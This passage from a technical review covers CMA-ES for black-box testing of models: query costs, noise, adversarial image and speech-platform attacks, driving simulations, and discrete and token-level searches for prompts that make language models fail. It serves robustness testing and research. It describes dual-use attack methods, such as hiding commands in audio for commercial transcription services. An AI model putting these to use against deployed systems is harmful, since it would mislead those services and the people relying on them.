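For a version of CMA-ES without the evolution paths, Gissler first proved linear convergence on a simple class of functions, then used invariance to linear transformations to extend the result, at the same rate, to stretched and tilted versions of those functions. On a round bowl, the expected value of the covariance matrix C, suitably normalised, tends to the identity matrix I. By the same invariance, on a stretched and tilted bowl with Hessian H, it tends to H^(−1/2) I H^(−1/2) = H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian.

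These proofs do use smoothness, which may be one reason people list it as an assumption. But they need it for the shape of the contours or, in Gissler's 2026 theorem, for a small neighbourhood of one minimum, and the score can still jump from one contour to the next. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models* explicitly rules out plateaus by requiring that no region of positive volume share a single score, so that ties have probability zero.

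These guarantees are of limited use to a tester, since the minimum may not be a failure. Toure and colleagues' method also does not show how the number of queries grows with the dimension.

### The price of dimensions

Suppose a tester wants to search over prompts of 20 tokens, and the model represents each token by an embedding of 4,096 numbers. One candidate then has

n = 20 × 4,096 = 81,920

numbers, and C has about 3.36 billion distinct entries. By Hansen's default formulas, the rank-one learning rate c_1 is about 3 in 10 billion, and a generation contains only 37 candidates.

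These figures determine how long it takes to learn C. Without the active update, each generation keeps a share 1 − c_1 − c_μ of the old matrix. After 1/(c_1 + c_μ) generations, the original matrix's weight has fallen to 37%, and new information makes up the other 63%. The table shows what it takes to reach that point.

| Dimension n | Distinct entries in C | Candidates per generation | Generations | Queries |
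|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 28 | 280 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 17 | 1,200 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 24 | 81,000 | 2 million |
| 81,920 | 3.36 billion | 37 | 350 million | 13 billion |

At a hundred queries a second, 13 billion queries would take about four years. Storing C is the smaller problem, since 3.36 billion numbers take up about 27 gigabytes.

The last row overstates the difficulty if only one direction in the landscape matters, because the evolution path can find a single long axis much sooner. But even on a round bowl, where there is no need to learn C, an efficient search needs about 9.2n queries to get ten times closer to the minimum, or 750,000 for the 20-token prompt.

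The same σ also produces larger steps in higher dimensions. A typical sample lies about σ√n from the mean, so with σ = 0.01 the distance is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 2.9 in 81,920. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) shows that σ has to shrink faster than 1/√n as n grows for the samples to stay within any fixed neighbourhood of the mean. A σ that keeps the search local in a driving simulator could therefore place candidates far from the mean in an embedding space.

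### Cheaper versions of C

CMA-ES still has to learn a full matrix when it uses the faster matrix updates that de Nobel and colleagues tested. To save queries, it has to learn fewer numbers.

A diagonal, or separable, version of CMA-ES learns one variance per coordinate, which is 81,920 numbers for the 20-token prompt, so it can learn faster. The version that Ros and Hansen published in 2008 multiplies the learning rates by (n + 2)/3, which would reduce the 13 billion queries to about 470,000. But a diagonal matrix cannot represent relations between coordinates, such as when a change to one token helps only if another token changes with it. The algorithm also loses its invariance to rotation, so its success depends on whether the embedding's axes line up with the directions that matter.

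Low-rank versions add a few freely oriented directions. A simple form is C = D(I + vvᵀ)D, where D is diagonal and v is a single vector, so storing C takes 2n numbers. Limited-memory versions don't store C. They keep a few dozen vectors from the evolution path and use them to stretch each new sample. With 37 vectors, this takes about 3 million numbers, a thousandth of the full matrix. Both kinds work well if the score has a few important directions, at angles the algorithm can discover, but do badly when thousands of directions all need different step sizes.

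The simplest option is to drop the covariance matrix C and adapt only the mean m and the step size σ. The search then doesn't have to learn the shape of the objective, but if the objective is much steeper in one direction than in the others, that direction limits the step size for all of them. A tester can also keep the full algorithm and search only a random subspace of the embeddings, though the failures may lie outside it.

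### Noise and swapped ranks

Noise harms the search only when it changes the ranking of the candidates. Suppose two candidates have true scores of 0.40 and 0.50, and each measurement adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worse candidate will rank first 24% of the time. If the true scores are 0.40 and 0.41, it will rank first 47% of the time. Noise therefore tends to do the most harm late in a search, when the candidates have become similar. In experiments by Nomura and colleagues, noise had a negligible effect until the scores fell to about the size of the noise.

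Pass/fail results are worse for ranking prompts. If a language model that samples its replies at random fails on 30% of runs with prompt A and 20% with prompt B, one run of each will produce a tie 62% of the time and wrongly rank B above A 14% of the time. The tester would need about 100 runs of each prompt to bring the chance of a wrong order down to 5%.

A judge can add two kinds of error. It may give the same reply different scores on different occasions, which averaging can reduce. It may also misjudge a certain kind of reply every time, and this bias changes the search landscape in a way that averaging can't correct. Repeating the judgement also doesn't reduce the randomness of the reply, so the tester has to generate new replies as well.

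The most direct remedy is to evaluate each candidate several times and average the scores. Four measurements halve the noise in each score, and in the example with scores of 0.40 and 0.50 they reduce the chance of a swap from 24% to 8%. Sixteen measurements reduce it to 0.2%, but each generation then needs 16 times as many queries.

Increasing the population size λ uses the extra queries to evaluate new candidates. Each candidate's rank is as unreliable as before, but the errors partly cancel in the weighted average. Nomura and colleagues describe the search as a steady drift plus a random disturbance proportional to √(η/λ), where η is a common factor applied to the learning rates. Quadrupling λ or dividing η by four halves the disturbance but, at a fixed step size, quadruples the queries needed for the same progress. Toure and colleagues add that the best step size grows with the population,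 so a moderately larger population can be nearly as efficient per query as a small one.

Moving the mean by less than the full average step has a further benefit. Hansen notes that the best σ then becomes larger, so the candidates lie farther apart and their true scores usually differ more, while the noise stays the same.

A tester rarely knows in advance how low to set the learning rate η, so Nomura and colleagues adapt it during the run, raising it when recent updates mostly point the same way and lowering it when they mostly cancel. In ten-dimensional tests with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the default algorithm stalled short of the optimum, while the adaptive version did about as well as one with a low fixed η. With variance one million, even the low fixed setting stalled, but the adaptive version kept improving. The adaptive version was slower than the default on some easy functions,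 though. These results show that CMA-ES can tolerate severe noise, but the runs could use up to 100 million queries, more than most testers of language models could make.

### The requirements

CMA-ES needs the following from a search space and its score:

1. The tester can run the model on any vector that the Gaussian produces, or on something so close to it that the updates remain valid.
2. Averaging good candidates tends to give a good candidate.
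3. Candidates drawn at the current step size get different scores, and the differences follow some overall trend.
4. Noise in the model's outputs and in the judge is small enough, after any averaging, to leave the ranking mostly right.
5. The dimension is low enough for the algorithm to learn C within the available queries, or the landscape is simple enough for a cheaper version of C.

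## Which failures has it found in images, sound and simulated driving?

An image is a grid of brightness values, so CMA-ES can search over changes to it directly. The usual test starts with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly. The tester then looks for a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier mislabel it, though a person still sees the same picture. To keep the change small, the tester sets a limit, ε, on how far each value can move. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 lets each value move by up to 5% of the full range.

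Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and convolutional networks from the 2010s such as Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Producing any wrong label is much easier than producing a particular one chosen in advance.

### Tiles instead of pixels

An input to Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, far too many for CMA-ES. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, divided each image into square tiles and changed all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. With three colours, a grid of 50 by 50 tiles leaves 7,500 numbers to search. Each change was scored by the log-probability of the correct label.

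Tiles also suit these convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters that each combine a patch of neighbouring pixels. Suppose a filter averages a patch of 6 × 6 pixels. Changing every pixel by ε in the same direction changes the average by ε, but if each pixel goes up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel and the average typically changes by only ε/6. Ilyas and colleagues proposed tiling after noticing that neighbouring pixels tend to push the classifier's output in the same direction.

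Tiles can cause failures without a search. When Meunier and colleagues set each tile to +ε or −ε by coin toss, a single try often changed the network's label. The most damaging number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every noise level they tested.

Random search is a serious baseline. On Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image, it changed the label of 38% of the images. When it succeeded, it typically did so within about five queries. CMA-ES succeeded on 99.2% of the images and needed 630 queries on average. It was only slightly better than the strongest earlier method, the parsimonious attack, which reached 98.4% with 702 queries. That attack is a combinatorial search that sets every change to +ε or −ε. When the attacks had to produce a specific wrong label and were allowed 100,000 queries, both methods succeeded on all 1,000 images. CMA-ES needed 6,662 queries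 on average and the parsimonious attack needed 7,184.

Other methods did better than CMA-ES in some of these comparisons. When any wrong label counted as success, a (1+1)-ES that occasionally takes very long steps needed a median of 63 queries, against 259 for CMA-ES, although the (1+1)-ES failed on more images. The parsimonious attack also did better on a network trained on adversarial images to make it robust. It fooled that network on 42% of images with 1,130 queries on average, while CMA-ES fooled it on 40.2% and needed at least 1,676.

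Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, searched for a small pattern that they could repeat across any picture. They note that a smaller pattern is easier to search for because it has fewer numbers, but it also restricts how the picture can be changed, so the best available change may be less effective.

### One candidate or a population

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared CMA-ES with two related methods, the (1+1)-ES and natural evolution strategies (NES). All three searched a 32 × 32 grid with three colour channels, 3,072 numbers in all, and could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of images on which each method succeeded.

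| Test | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ε = 0.05 | 80.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Inception-v3, ε = 0.05 | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, label chosen in advance | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES had a larger lead on harder tests, but its advantage in query counts was less clear. On ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, CMA-ES used a mean of 294 queries and the (1+1)-ES used 2,994, but the medians were 21 and 17. Most images were easy for both methods. On the difficult ones, the (1+1)-ES usually used its whole budget without success, which raised its mean.

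Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did best because it used a population of 25, while they ran the other two methods with one candidate at a time. That is plausible, but it also means they compared CMA-ES with weak versions of those methods. NES normally averages over many samples, so a population of one is hardly a fair test of it. Meunier and colleagues got 87.6% on Inception-v3 with an ordinary Gaussian (1+1)-ES, compared with Qiu and colleagues' 69.5%, using the same ε and budget and a grid of almost the same size. The advantage of CMA-ES on hard images is probably real, but smaller than the table suggests.

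### When the classifier returns only a label

These experiments all used the classifier's probabilities or the raw numbers behind them. Many services return only the label, which doesn't show whether a change has brought the classifier closer to a mistake. Testers then usually search for the smallest change that makes the label wrong, using the size of the change as the score.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, showed that CMA-ES can use people's choices instead of a numerical score. They gave people the candidates from CMA-ES and asked them to pick the ones that looked most like the original. This was enough because CMA-ES requires only a selection of the best candidates. With at most 20 candidates per generation, the search found misclassified digits, small photographs and traffic signs after a participant had answered around ten questions.

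*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) introduces DACES, which scores each candidate by its distance from the original image, plus a large penalty if the label is still correct. If every candidate keeps the correct label at the start, they all get the same penalty, so the ranking depends only on distance and the search heads back to the original image. To avoid this, DACES holds the mean at the original and increases σ every generation until a candidate gets a wrong label, and then begins the normal search.

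The second change saves queries. The tester can compute the distance from the original without running the classifier, so DACES knows which candidates are closest before it spends a query. It then decides how many to check:

1. At first it queries only the closest candidate. If that one has a wrong label, DACES assumes that all the others, which lie farther out, do too.
2. Once the closest candidate has come back with the correct label, DACES queries about the closest 30% and assumes that the rest are failures.
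3. When at least three quarters of that group have the correct label, it queries the whole population. It can return to checking 30% later.

The assumption is sometimes wrong, but the mistakes tend to have little effect. In a population of 23, the six best candidates carry about 88% of the weight in the new mean, so a wrong guess about the fifteenth barely changes it. DACES queried only the closest 30% of candidates in 62% of its generations, and every candidate in almost all the rest. With a population of 21 and a limit of 30,000 queries, ordinary CMA-ES would run for 1,428 generations. DACES averaged 2,575, or 80% more.

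Duwe and colleagues tested DACES on 200 ImageNet photographs for each of seven networks. It always found a failure, so the table compares how small it could make the change, measured as the median Euclidean distance from the original after 30,000 queries.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Average, 7 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 1.25 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 1.58 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 1.36 | 1.07 | 2.30 | 1.76 |
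| HopSkipJump | 1.48 | 1.29 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| CGBA | 4.36 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 3.77 |
| Triangle Attack | 3.96 | 3.85 | 7.78 | 5.46 |

HopSkipJump and CGBA estimate the direction of the boundary between right and wrong labels, while the Triangle Attack constructs triangles between images to get closer to the original. DACES has the best average because it does reasonably well on every model. CGBA made changes half as large as DACES did on VGG-16 and on ViT, a vision transformer, but did badly on the ResNets. With only 1,000 queries, the Triangle Attack did better than DACES, with an average distance of 8.9 against 20.1.

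The abstract also claims the best average performance on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, but the paper's own results contradict this. CGBA and HopSkipJump both did better than DACES there when averaged over the whole run, and HopSkipJump led by a factor of three or more on three of the four networks. DACES also had the advantage of an automatic tuner choosing its settings, while its rivals kept their published ones. But in a test without the tuning, the difference mostly disappeared after 10,000 queries.

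DACES was also faster, taking 25 seconds per ImageNet image on a GPU, compared with 75 for CGBA and 300 for the (1+1)-CMA-ES, which must evaluate each candidate before generating the next.

### Speech

A few seconds of recorded speech contain nearly a hundred thousand numbers, and audio has no equivalent of a square image tile. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on the speech-to-text services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. The goal was to make a recording that sounds like a song or an ordinary sentence but is transcribed as a command such as "open the door". The attacks used only the final transcription and took up to 30,000 queries per recording, or up to 10,000 on Google.

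The search starts with a recording of a synthetic voice speaking the command, which the service transcribes correctly. It then moves the recording towards the harmless one while keeping the transcription the same. Every method of this kind has a success rate of 100% because it starts with the target transcription, so the rate doesn't measure the quality of the search. These methods should be compared by signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the added sound is quieter.

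By this measure, CMA-ES on its own did poorly. A (1+1)-CMA-ES with a diagonal covariance matrix averaged 7.1 decibels, meaning the original recording had about five times the power of the added noise. The boundary attack, an older method that takes random steps along the edge of the failure region, averaged 8.5 decibels. On services that recognise who is speaking, CMA-ES did slightly better than the boundary attack, with 8.1 decibels against 7.9.

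Zheng and colleagues got much better results with Occam, a method that divides the recording's numbers into groups and runs CMA-ES on one group at a time, keeping the rest at their best values so far. It tries several ways of forming the groups, such as stretches of neighbouring samples or random sets, and favours those that have worked. This raised the average signal-to-noise ratio to 14.4 decibels, which means the recording had 27 times the power of the noise. One likely reason is that a change to a small part of a recording is less likely to destroy the transcription than a random change to all of it.

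The choice of coordinates can matter more than the choice of optimiser. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested the smallest version of the speech recogniser Whisper with an evolutionary algorithm other than CMA-ES. They searched inside a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme (a single speech sound) by 512 numbers. The search chose one number per phoneme, which set how far to blend that phoneme with random noise, and the model turned the result into a recording. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm directly on the sound wave.

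The search over phonemes changed Whisper's transcription of 98% of the 100 test sentences, and the search over the sound wave changed 99%. Ten listeners rated the audio quality of the phoneme version at 4.8 out of 5, almost the same as unaltered speech, but rated the sound-wave version at 1.2. The phoneme search produced clear speech that Whisper transcribed incorrectly, for instance writing "hikes" as "Heiks", while the sound-wave search mostly produced noise. These ratings are stronger evidence than the success rates, which are generous because Wilbrand Peña and colleagues count any change in the transcription, even one that falls short of the thresholds they set for the search.

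### Simulated cars and robots

A driving scenario takes far fewer numbers to describe than a picture. One standard test case in the control literature is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose inputs are throttle and brake signals over time. Testers usually divide each signal into segments of constant value, so with five segments per signal, a candidate is ten numbers. A requirement might limit the speed of the car or the engine, and the score is the robustness margin that Corso and colleagues describe.

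CMA-ES is a standard optimiser for this kind of problem, but it can converge on the wrong part of the search space. In 2018 Zhang, Ernst and colleagues added a tree search that first selects which part of each signal's range CMA-ES explores. The combined method found failures more reliably than CMA-ES alone on the harder requirements.

Engine speed reaches thousands of revolutions per minute, while vehicle speed reaches only a hundred or so. A tester who combines the two margins therefore has to rescale them first, or the engine-speed margin will dominate the score.

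### Keeping different failures

CMA-ES narrows its distribution around one region. If it finds that a car crashes when a van pulls out from the left at 30 km/h, the next hundred failures may involve the same van at speeds such as 30.1 and 29.8 km/h, and a developer learns little from them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* that attacks that differ in behaviour can expose different weaknesses, and that a search has to preserve this variety deliberately. Restarting the search helps, but a new run can still find the same failure.

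MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps an archive of candidates in a grid. The tester defines the grid by choosing a few features that describe a result, such as the speed of the other vehicle and the angle of approach, and dividing each into ranges. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. The algorithm picks a candidate from a random occupied cell, changes it slightly, runs the simulation and works out which cell the result belongs in. It stores the new candidate there if the cell is empty or if the new candidate scores better than the current one. Crashes at 30 km/h from the left therefore fill only one cell, however many the search finds.

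The changes in MAP-Elites are undirected. CMA-ME (covariance matrix adaptation MAP-Elites), published by Matthew Fontaine and colleagues in 2020, uses CMA-ES to propose candidates and ranks them by what they add to the archive. Candidates that fill an empty cell come first, then those that improve on an occupant, then the rest. A candidate that scores 0.4 and lands in an empty cell therefore ranks above one that scores 0.1 and lands in a cell whose occupant scored 0.05, although the second is closer to failure. The updates to m, σ and C stay the same, since CMA-ES works with any ranking. When a generation adds nothing to the archive, the search restarts from a random candidate in it.

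Fontaine and Stefanos Nikolaidis tested the archive idea in 2021 on a robot arm that predicts which of two objects its human operator wants and helps to reach it. They searched for scenarios in which reaching the object takes a long time. Four numbers give the positions of the objects, and several more describe how the operator strays from the ideal movement. MAP-Elites explored the range of scenarios better than random sampling or CMA-ES, which does not reward variety.

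An archive takes more queries because the search has to fill many cells instead of one, and each added feature multiplies the number of cells. The tester also has to guess in advance which features matter. If scores are noisy, a candidate that scored well by luck can occupy a cell for a long time. Dong and colleagues mention variants designed for uncertain scores. Researchers have used archives to collect different prompts that make language models fail.

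### How these cases meet the requirements

Meunier and colleagues kept every sampled change within the allowed range by passing each number through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying the result by ε. Qiu and colleagues instead clipped the numbers at ±ε. They started from a standard Gaussian, so with ε = 0.05 about 96% of the values in a first candidate would have been at the limit. This is nearly the same as choosing +ε or −ε at random for each tile, which helps to explain why half the images took only a few queries. It also shows that CMA-ES can still work with heavy clipping when the sign of a number matters more than its size.

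A small change to an image affects the classifier's output roughly in proportion to its size, and the effects of two small changes roughly add up. If two changes both lower the probability of the correct label, their average should usually lower it too, which makes averages useful to the search. This is less certain for a whole driving scenario, where averaging a crash from the left with a crash from the right may not produce a crash.

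**Different scores.** Probabilities and miss distances easily give candidates different scores, but labels alone do not, so the label-only methods ranked failures by their distance from the original. That works only if the tester has a failure to start from or can reach one by making σ larger. This is easy with images, because a large enough change will make any classifier fail.

The image classifiers gave the same output each time for a given input, and Wilbrand Peña and colleagues set Whisper to do the same, so there was little noise in the scores. Willmott and colleagues had more noise because they scored each candidate on a different batch of photographs. They chose CMA-ES partly because it uses only the candidates' ranking.

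Of the requirements, **low dimension** is the one the image experiments come closest to breaking. Under Hansen's default formulas, the 400 generations that Qiu and colleagues allowed would replace only about 0.05% of the starting covariance matrix in 3,072 dimensions. For Meunier and colleagues' grid of 7,500 numbers and 10,000 queries, the figure is below 0.01%. The matrix was still almost exactly the identity when these searches ended, apart perhaps from some stretching in a direction of steady progress, so their success must have come mainly from the averaging and the step size.

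CMA-ES learns a diagonal matrix much faster than a full one, but this didn't help in the hardest of these tests, where the wrong label was chosen in advance. Meunier and colleagues succeeded on 94% of images with the diagonal version and on 100% with the full one, even though the full version had learned almost nothing about the shape of the landscape. But for the car with ten inputs, CMA-ES can learn most of C in about 280 queries.

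## What happens when sampled numbers are rounded to discrete choices?

Many driving scenarios include discrete inputs, such as the number of pedestrians or whether it is raining. The simplest way to include them in a CMA-ES search is to keep the Gaussian and round each sample before running the model. If the search draws 2.7 pedestrians, the simulator runs with three. The search uses the rounded value only to get a score, and it updates m, σ and C from the original 2.7. The updates therefore still use samples that follow the Gaussian, as Hansen's method requires.

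A tester could encode a prompt the same way, as a list of token numbers. Rounding is most likely to work for choices with a natural order, such as the number of pedestrians, but it causes problems even then.

### How rounding stalls the search

Rounding makes the score constant within each interval of samples that round to the same value. For example, every sample between 2.5 and 3.5 gives three pedestrians, so moving within that interval doesn't change the score. A wide Gaussian covers several intervals, so the ranking of samples still shows which direction is better. Once the Gaussian is so narrow that all samples fall within one interval, they round to the same value, and the ranking no longer shows whether another value would be better.

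Take a switch for rain, where samples above 0.5 mean rain and the rest mean dry weather. Suppose rainy candidates ranked well early on, so the mean for this coordinate is now 0.9, but the car actually fails in dry weather. The chance that a sample falls below 0.5 depends on the standard deviation in this coordinate:

| Standard deviation | Distance to the threshold | Share of samples with dry weather |
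|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 standard deviation | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 8 | practically none |

With 16 candidates per generation, a standard deviation of 0.1 produces one dry candidate about every 2,000 generations.

The standard deviation shrinks because all coordinates share the step size σ. As the search converges on the best speeds and distances, σ falls, and the Gaussian also narrows along the rain coordinate, whether or not the search has found the right weather. C could in principle offset this by stretching the Gaussian along that coordinate, but CMA-ES updates C from the ranking, and steps in the rain coordinate no longer affect the ranking.

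The same thing happens when every coordinate is discrete. In *When to be Discrete*, Thomaser, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran ordinary CMA-ES on a round, bowl-shaped function with every coordinate rounded to a grid. Without rounding, all 100 runs in five dimensions reached the minimum in about 1,000 queries. With rounding, some runs finished sooner, because any point in the grid cell around the minimum now counted as the minimum, while others got stuck on a nearby plateau. Even in two dimensions, about 10% of runs had not found the minimum after 50,000 queries, and in the highest dimensions almost no runs had found it. Raising the limit from 5,000 queries to 50,000 made almost no difference.

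### Integer mutation

Hansen proposed a repair in 2011. When the standard deviation of an integer coordinate falls below half a step, the algorithm treats that coordinate as stuck and adds jumps to some candidates. In a generation of 16 with five stuck coordinates, seven candidates get a jump. The algorithm goes through the stuck coordinates in turn and moves each chosen candidate up or down by one step. About three times in ten, it adds further random jumps. It also leaves coordinates with a very small standard deviation out of the path length that controls σ, so that they don't shrink the Gaussian further.

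Hamano, Saito and colleagues (2022) report in *CMA-ES with Margin* that Hansen considered this method unsuitable for binary variables and for integers with fewer than ten possible values. They investigated why, using a test with 20 continuous and 20 binary variables in which negative samples became 0 and positive ones became 1.

The plateaus of a binary variable have no outer edge, so the mean can drift far from the threshold without changing the score. If it drifts to −3, a jump of one step reaches only −2, and both values round to 0. Hamano and colleagues tried to stop the drift by penalising samples outside the range from −1 to 1. Jumps could then cross the threshold, but because of the penalties, the candidates that had jumped did not rank in the better half. Only the better half moves the mean, so the search remained stuck.

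### The margin

The repair that Hamano and colleagues proposed sets a minimum probability, called the margin, for sampling a different value. After each update, the algorithm checks every discrete coordinate j for

Pr(the sample rounds to a different value from the mean) ≥ α, with α = 1/(nλ),

where n is the dimension and λ the number of candidates per generation. For a binary variable that fails this check, it moves the mean closer to the threshold ℓ:

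m_j ← ℓ + sign(m_j − ℓ) · min(|m_j − ℓ|, z s_j).

Here s_j is the standard deviation in that coordinate, and z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian sample exceeds with probability α. The mean stays on its side of the threshold, at most z standard deviations away.

In 60 dimensions λ is 16, so α = 1/960 and z is about 3.08. The margin moves the mean of the rain coordinate from 0.9 to 0.81 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and to 0.65 if it is 0.05. One sample in 960 has dry weather, however narrow the Gaussian becomes. If 30 of the 60 variables are binary and all 30 are at the margin, one of them changes about every other generation.

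When an integer has neighbours on both sides, the probability of sampling a value on each side must be at least α/2. The algorithm ensures this by moving the mean and stretching the samples along that coordinate before rounding them. It stretches only the samples it scores, so the update rules for σ and C stay the same.

Hamano and colleagues chose α by trying 48 values. When α was much larger, the integers changed so often that every run failed. When it was smaller, runs failed more often as the dimension grew.

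They compared the two repairs on test functions with 60 variables, half of them continuous. SphereOneMax adds a round, bowl-shaped function of the continuous variables to the number of binary variables that are still 0. EllipsoidLeadingOnes uses a stretched bowl and counts only the 1s before the first 0, so a binary variable has no effect until all the earlier ones are 1. In the last two functions, the discrete variables are integers from −10 to 10. The table shows how many of 100 runs found the optimum.

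| Function | Integer mutation | Integer mutation with range penalty | Margin | Median queries with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereOneMax | 46 | 21 | 100 | 12,408 |
| EllipsoidOneMax | 5 | 1 | 100 | 88,064 |
| EllipsoidLeadingOnes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 91,496 |
| SphereInt | 41 | 34 | 100 | 11,512 |
| EllipsoidInt | 54 | 54 | 100 | 42,000 |

On SphereOneMax, successful runs with integer mutation were faster, taking a median of 8,112 queries, but a tester would need about two runs on average to get one success. Integer mutation also failed about half the time on integers with 21 possible values, well above Hansen's limit of ten.

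These are artificial functions with a single clear trend, but Thomaser and colleagues got a similar result on their rounded bowl. At every grid spacing they tried, almost every run with the margin found the minimum within 50,000 queries.

### Moving too little and too much

The margin guarantees that the search will try other values, but not that it will move to them. Ikeda and Ono (2023), in *Natural Evolution Strategy for Mixed-Integer Black-Box Optimization*, studied functions in which the continuous variables have the larger effect on the score. On these functions, the Gaussian becomes tiny before the search has found the right integers. An occasional candidate with a better integer ranks well, but the mean moves only a tiny distance towards it. Their algorithm keeps a narrow Gaussian on the border between two plateaus, where it samples both values, and moves it to the next border when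 one value clearly does better. It found the optimum of these functions up to 3.7 times as often as CMA-ES with the margin.

Version 3.3.0 of the pycma library has a simpler safeguard, a lower limit on the variance of integer coordinates. *Benchmarking CMA-ES with Basic Integer Handling on a Mixed-Integer Test Problem Suite* reports that this version is competitive with other algorithms for mixed problems. A limit of this kind also works for integers with no maximum, whereas the margin requires a list of the allowed values, as *Addressing Unboundedness in Quadratically-Constrained Mixed-Integer Problems* (2024) points out.

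The opposite problem arises once the integers are right, because every further change to them spoils a candidate. Hamano, Nomura and colleagues (2025), in *CatCMA with Margin*, found that the rate of integer changes kept fluctuating at this stage, since it rises and falls with the shared σ. They added an upper limit, which allows the rate to rise for an integer only if a change to it has just produced one of the better candidates. This made the rate predictable enough for them to derive the margin mathematically:

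α = 1 − 0.73^(1/k), where k is the number of integer variables.

With this value, 73% of candidates keep all their integers, and there is at least a 95% probability that no more than half the candidates in a generation (rounded up) have a changed integer. The better-ranked half can then all have the right integers. For 30 integers among 60 variables, α is about 0.0104, ten times the older default.

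A lower limit alone can stop the search from finding the best continuous values. *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Hamano, Uchida and Shirakawa, 2026) proves this for a (1+1)-ES that starts with the right integers and ranks candidates first by their integers, then by their continuous variables. After each success, the algorithm increases σ, which also makes the integers change more often. If there are many integers, almost every new candidate then has a wrong one and counts as a failure, so the algorithm keeps reducing σ even though the continuous variables may still be far from the optimum. On average, the distance to the optimum never falls below a fixed fraction of its starting value.

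With the upper limit added, they proved linear convergence if the step-size rule aims for a low enough success rate. Rechenberg's target of one in five is low enough when there are as many integer variables as continuous ones. In their experiments with 100 of each, a (1+1)-CMA-ES with the margin and its usual step-size rule, which averages success over many generations, did not stall even without the upper limit. The stalling therefore comes from combining the lower limit with a step-size rule that reacts to each success or failure.

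With these repairs, CMA-ES is a reasonable choice for a driving test with a few switches and counts, but it is less useful when every input is a switch. Watanabe, Saito and colleagues (2023) found in *(1+1)-CMA-ES with Margin for Discrete and Mixed-Integer Problems* that their method did only about as well on binary problems as the (1+1)-EA, a basic algorithm that flips a few bits at random and keeps the result if it is no worse.

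### When a discrete algorithm does better

Thomaser and colleagues also ran two algorithms designed for discrete variables. One, an integer evolution strategy, moves each coordinate up or down by a random number of steps and adapts the typical size of the move. The other, a genetic algorithm, occasionally replaces a coordinate with a value drawn at random from the whole range. They tested both on five functions over the range from −5 to 5, with grid spacings from 0.001 to 2.

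CMA-ES with the margin did better than the integer strategy when the grid spacing was 0.01 or less, because the landscape was nearly continuous and learning its shape helped. At spacings between 0.01 and 1, the integer strategy was somewhat better, though rarely clearly so. At spacings of 1 or more, the two were about equal.

Rounding can also create local minima that the margin does not remove. On the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley with a single minimum, rounding to a spacing of 0.5 or more created several, and some runs of CMA-ES ended in them.

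The genetic algorithm most resembles a search over tokens because it ignores the order of the values. With a spacing of 0.001, which gives each coordinate about 10,000 possible values, it almost never found the minimum of the round bowl, even in two dimensions. The integer strategy found it at every spacing because it could use the fact that 2.001 is close to 2.002. A tester of language models doesn't have to find one exact optimum, so this comparison doesn't predict how many queries a text search would need. But it does show how much a search can gain from order when there are thousands of options, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has even more options and no useful order.

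### Why token numbers don't work

Searching over token numbers would reduce the number of dimensions, which is one problem with using CMA-ES on text. A prompt of 20 tokens becomes 20 numbers instead of 81,920 embedding values, few enough to learn a full covariance matrix. The tester would sample 20 numbers, round them to whole numbers, look up the corresponding tokens and send the text to the model.

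The arbitrary numbering of the tokens is a problem. The table shows a vocabulary of seven tokens under two different numberings. The prompt is one token long, and each token has the same score under both numberings.

| Token number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, first numbering | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scores, second numbering | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

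Both rows show the same testing problem, but the token numbering changes the search. In the first row, CMA-ES would soon move to the right. In the second, the two best tokens are numbers 2 and 4, and their average is number 3, which has the worst score. A tester can't choose the first numbering without already knowing the scores.

Tokenizers often number pieces of text roughly by how common they are, so a search might learn to prefer common tokens. But frequency is a poor guide to meaning, and neighbouring numbers can still belong to unrelated words. Even if tokens 1,200 and 31,800 both work well, there is no reason to expect token 16,500, halfway between them, to work too, whereas the speed halfway between two good walking speeds is a sensible one to try next.

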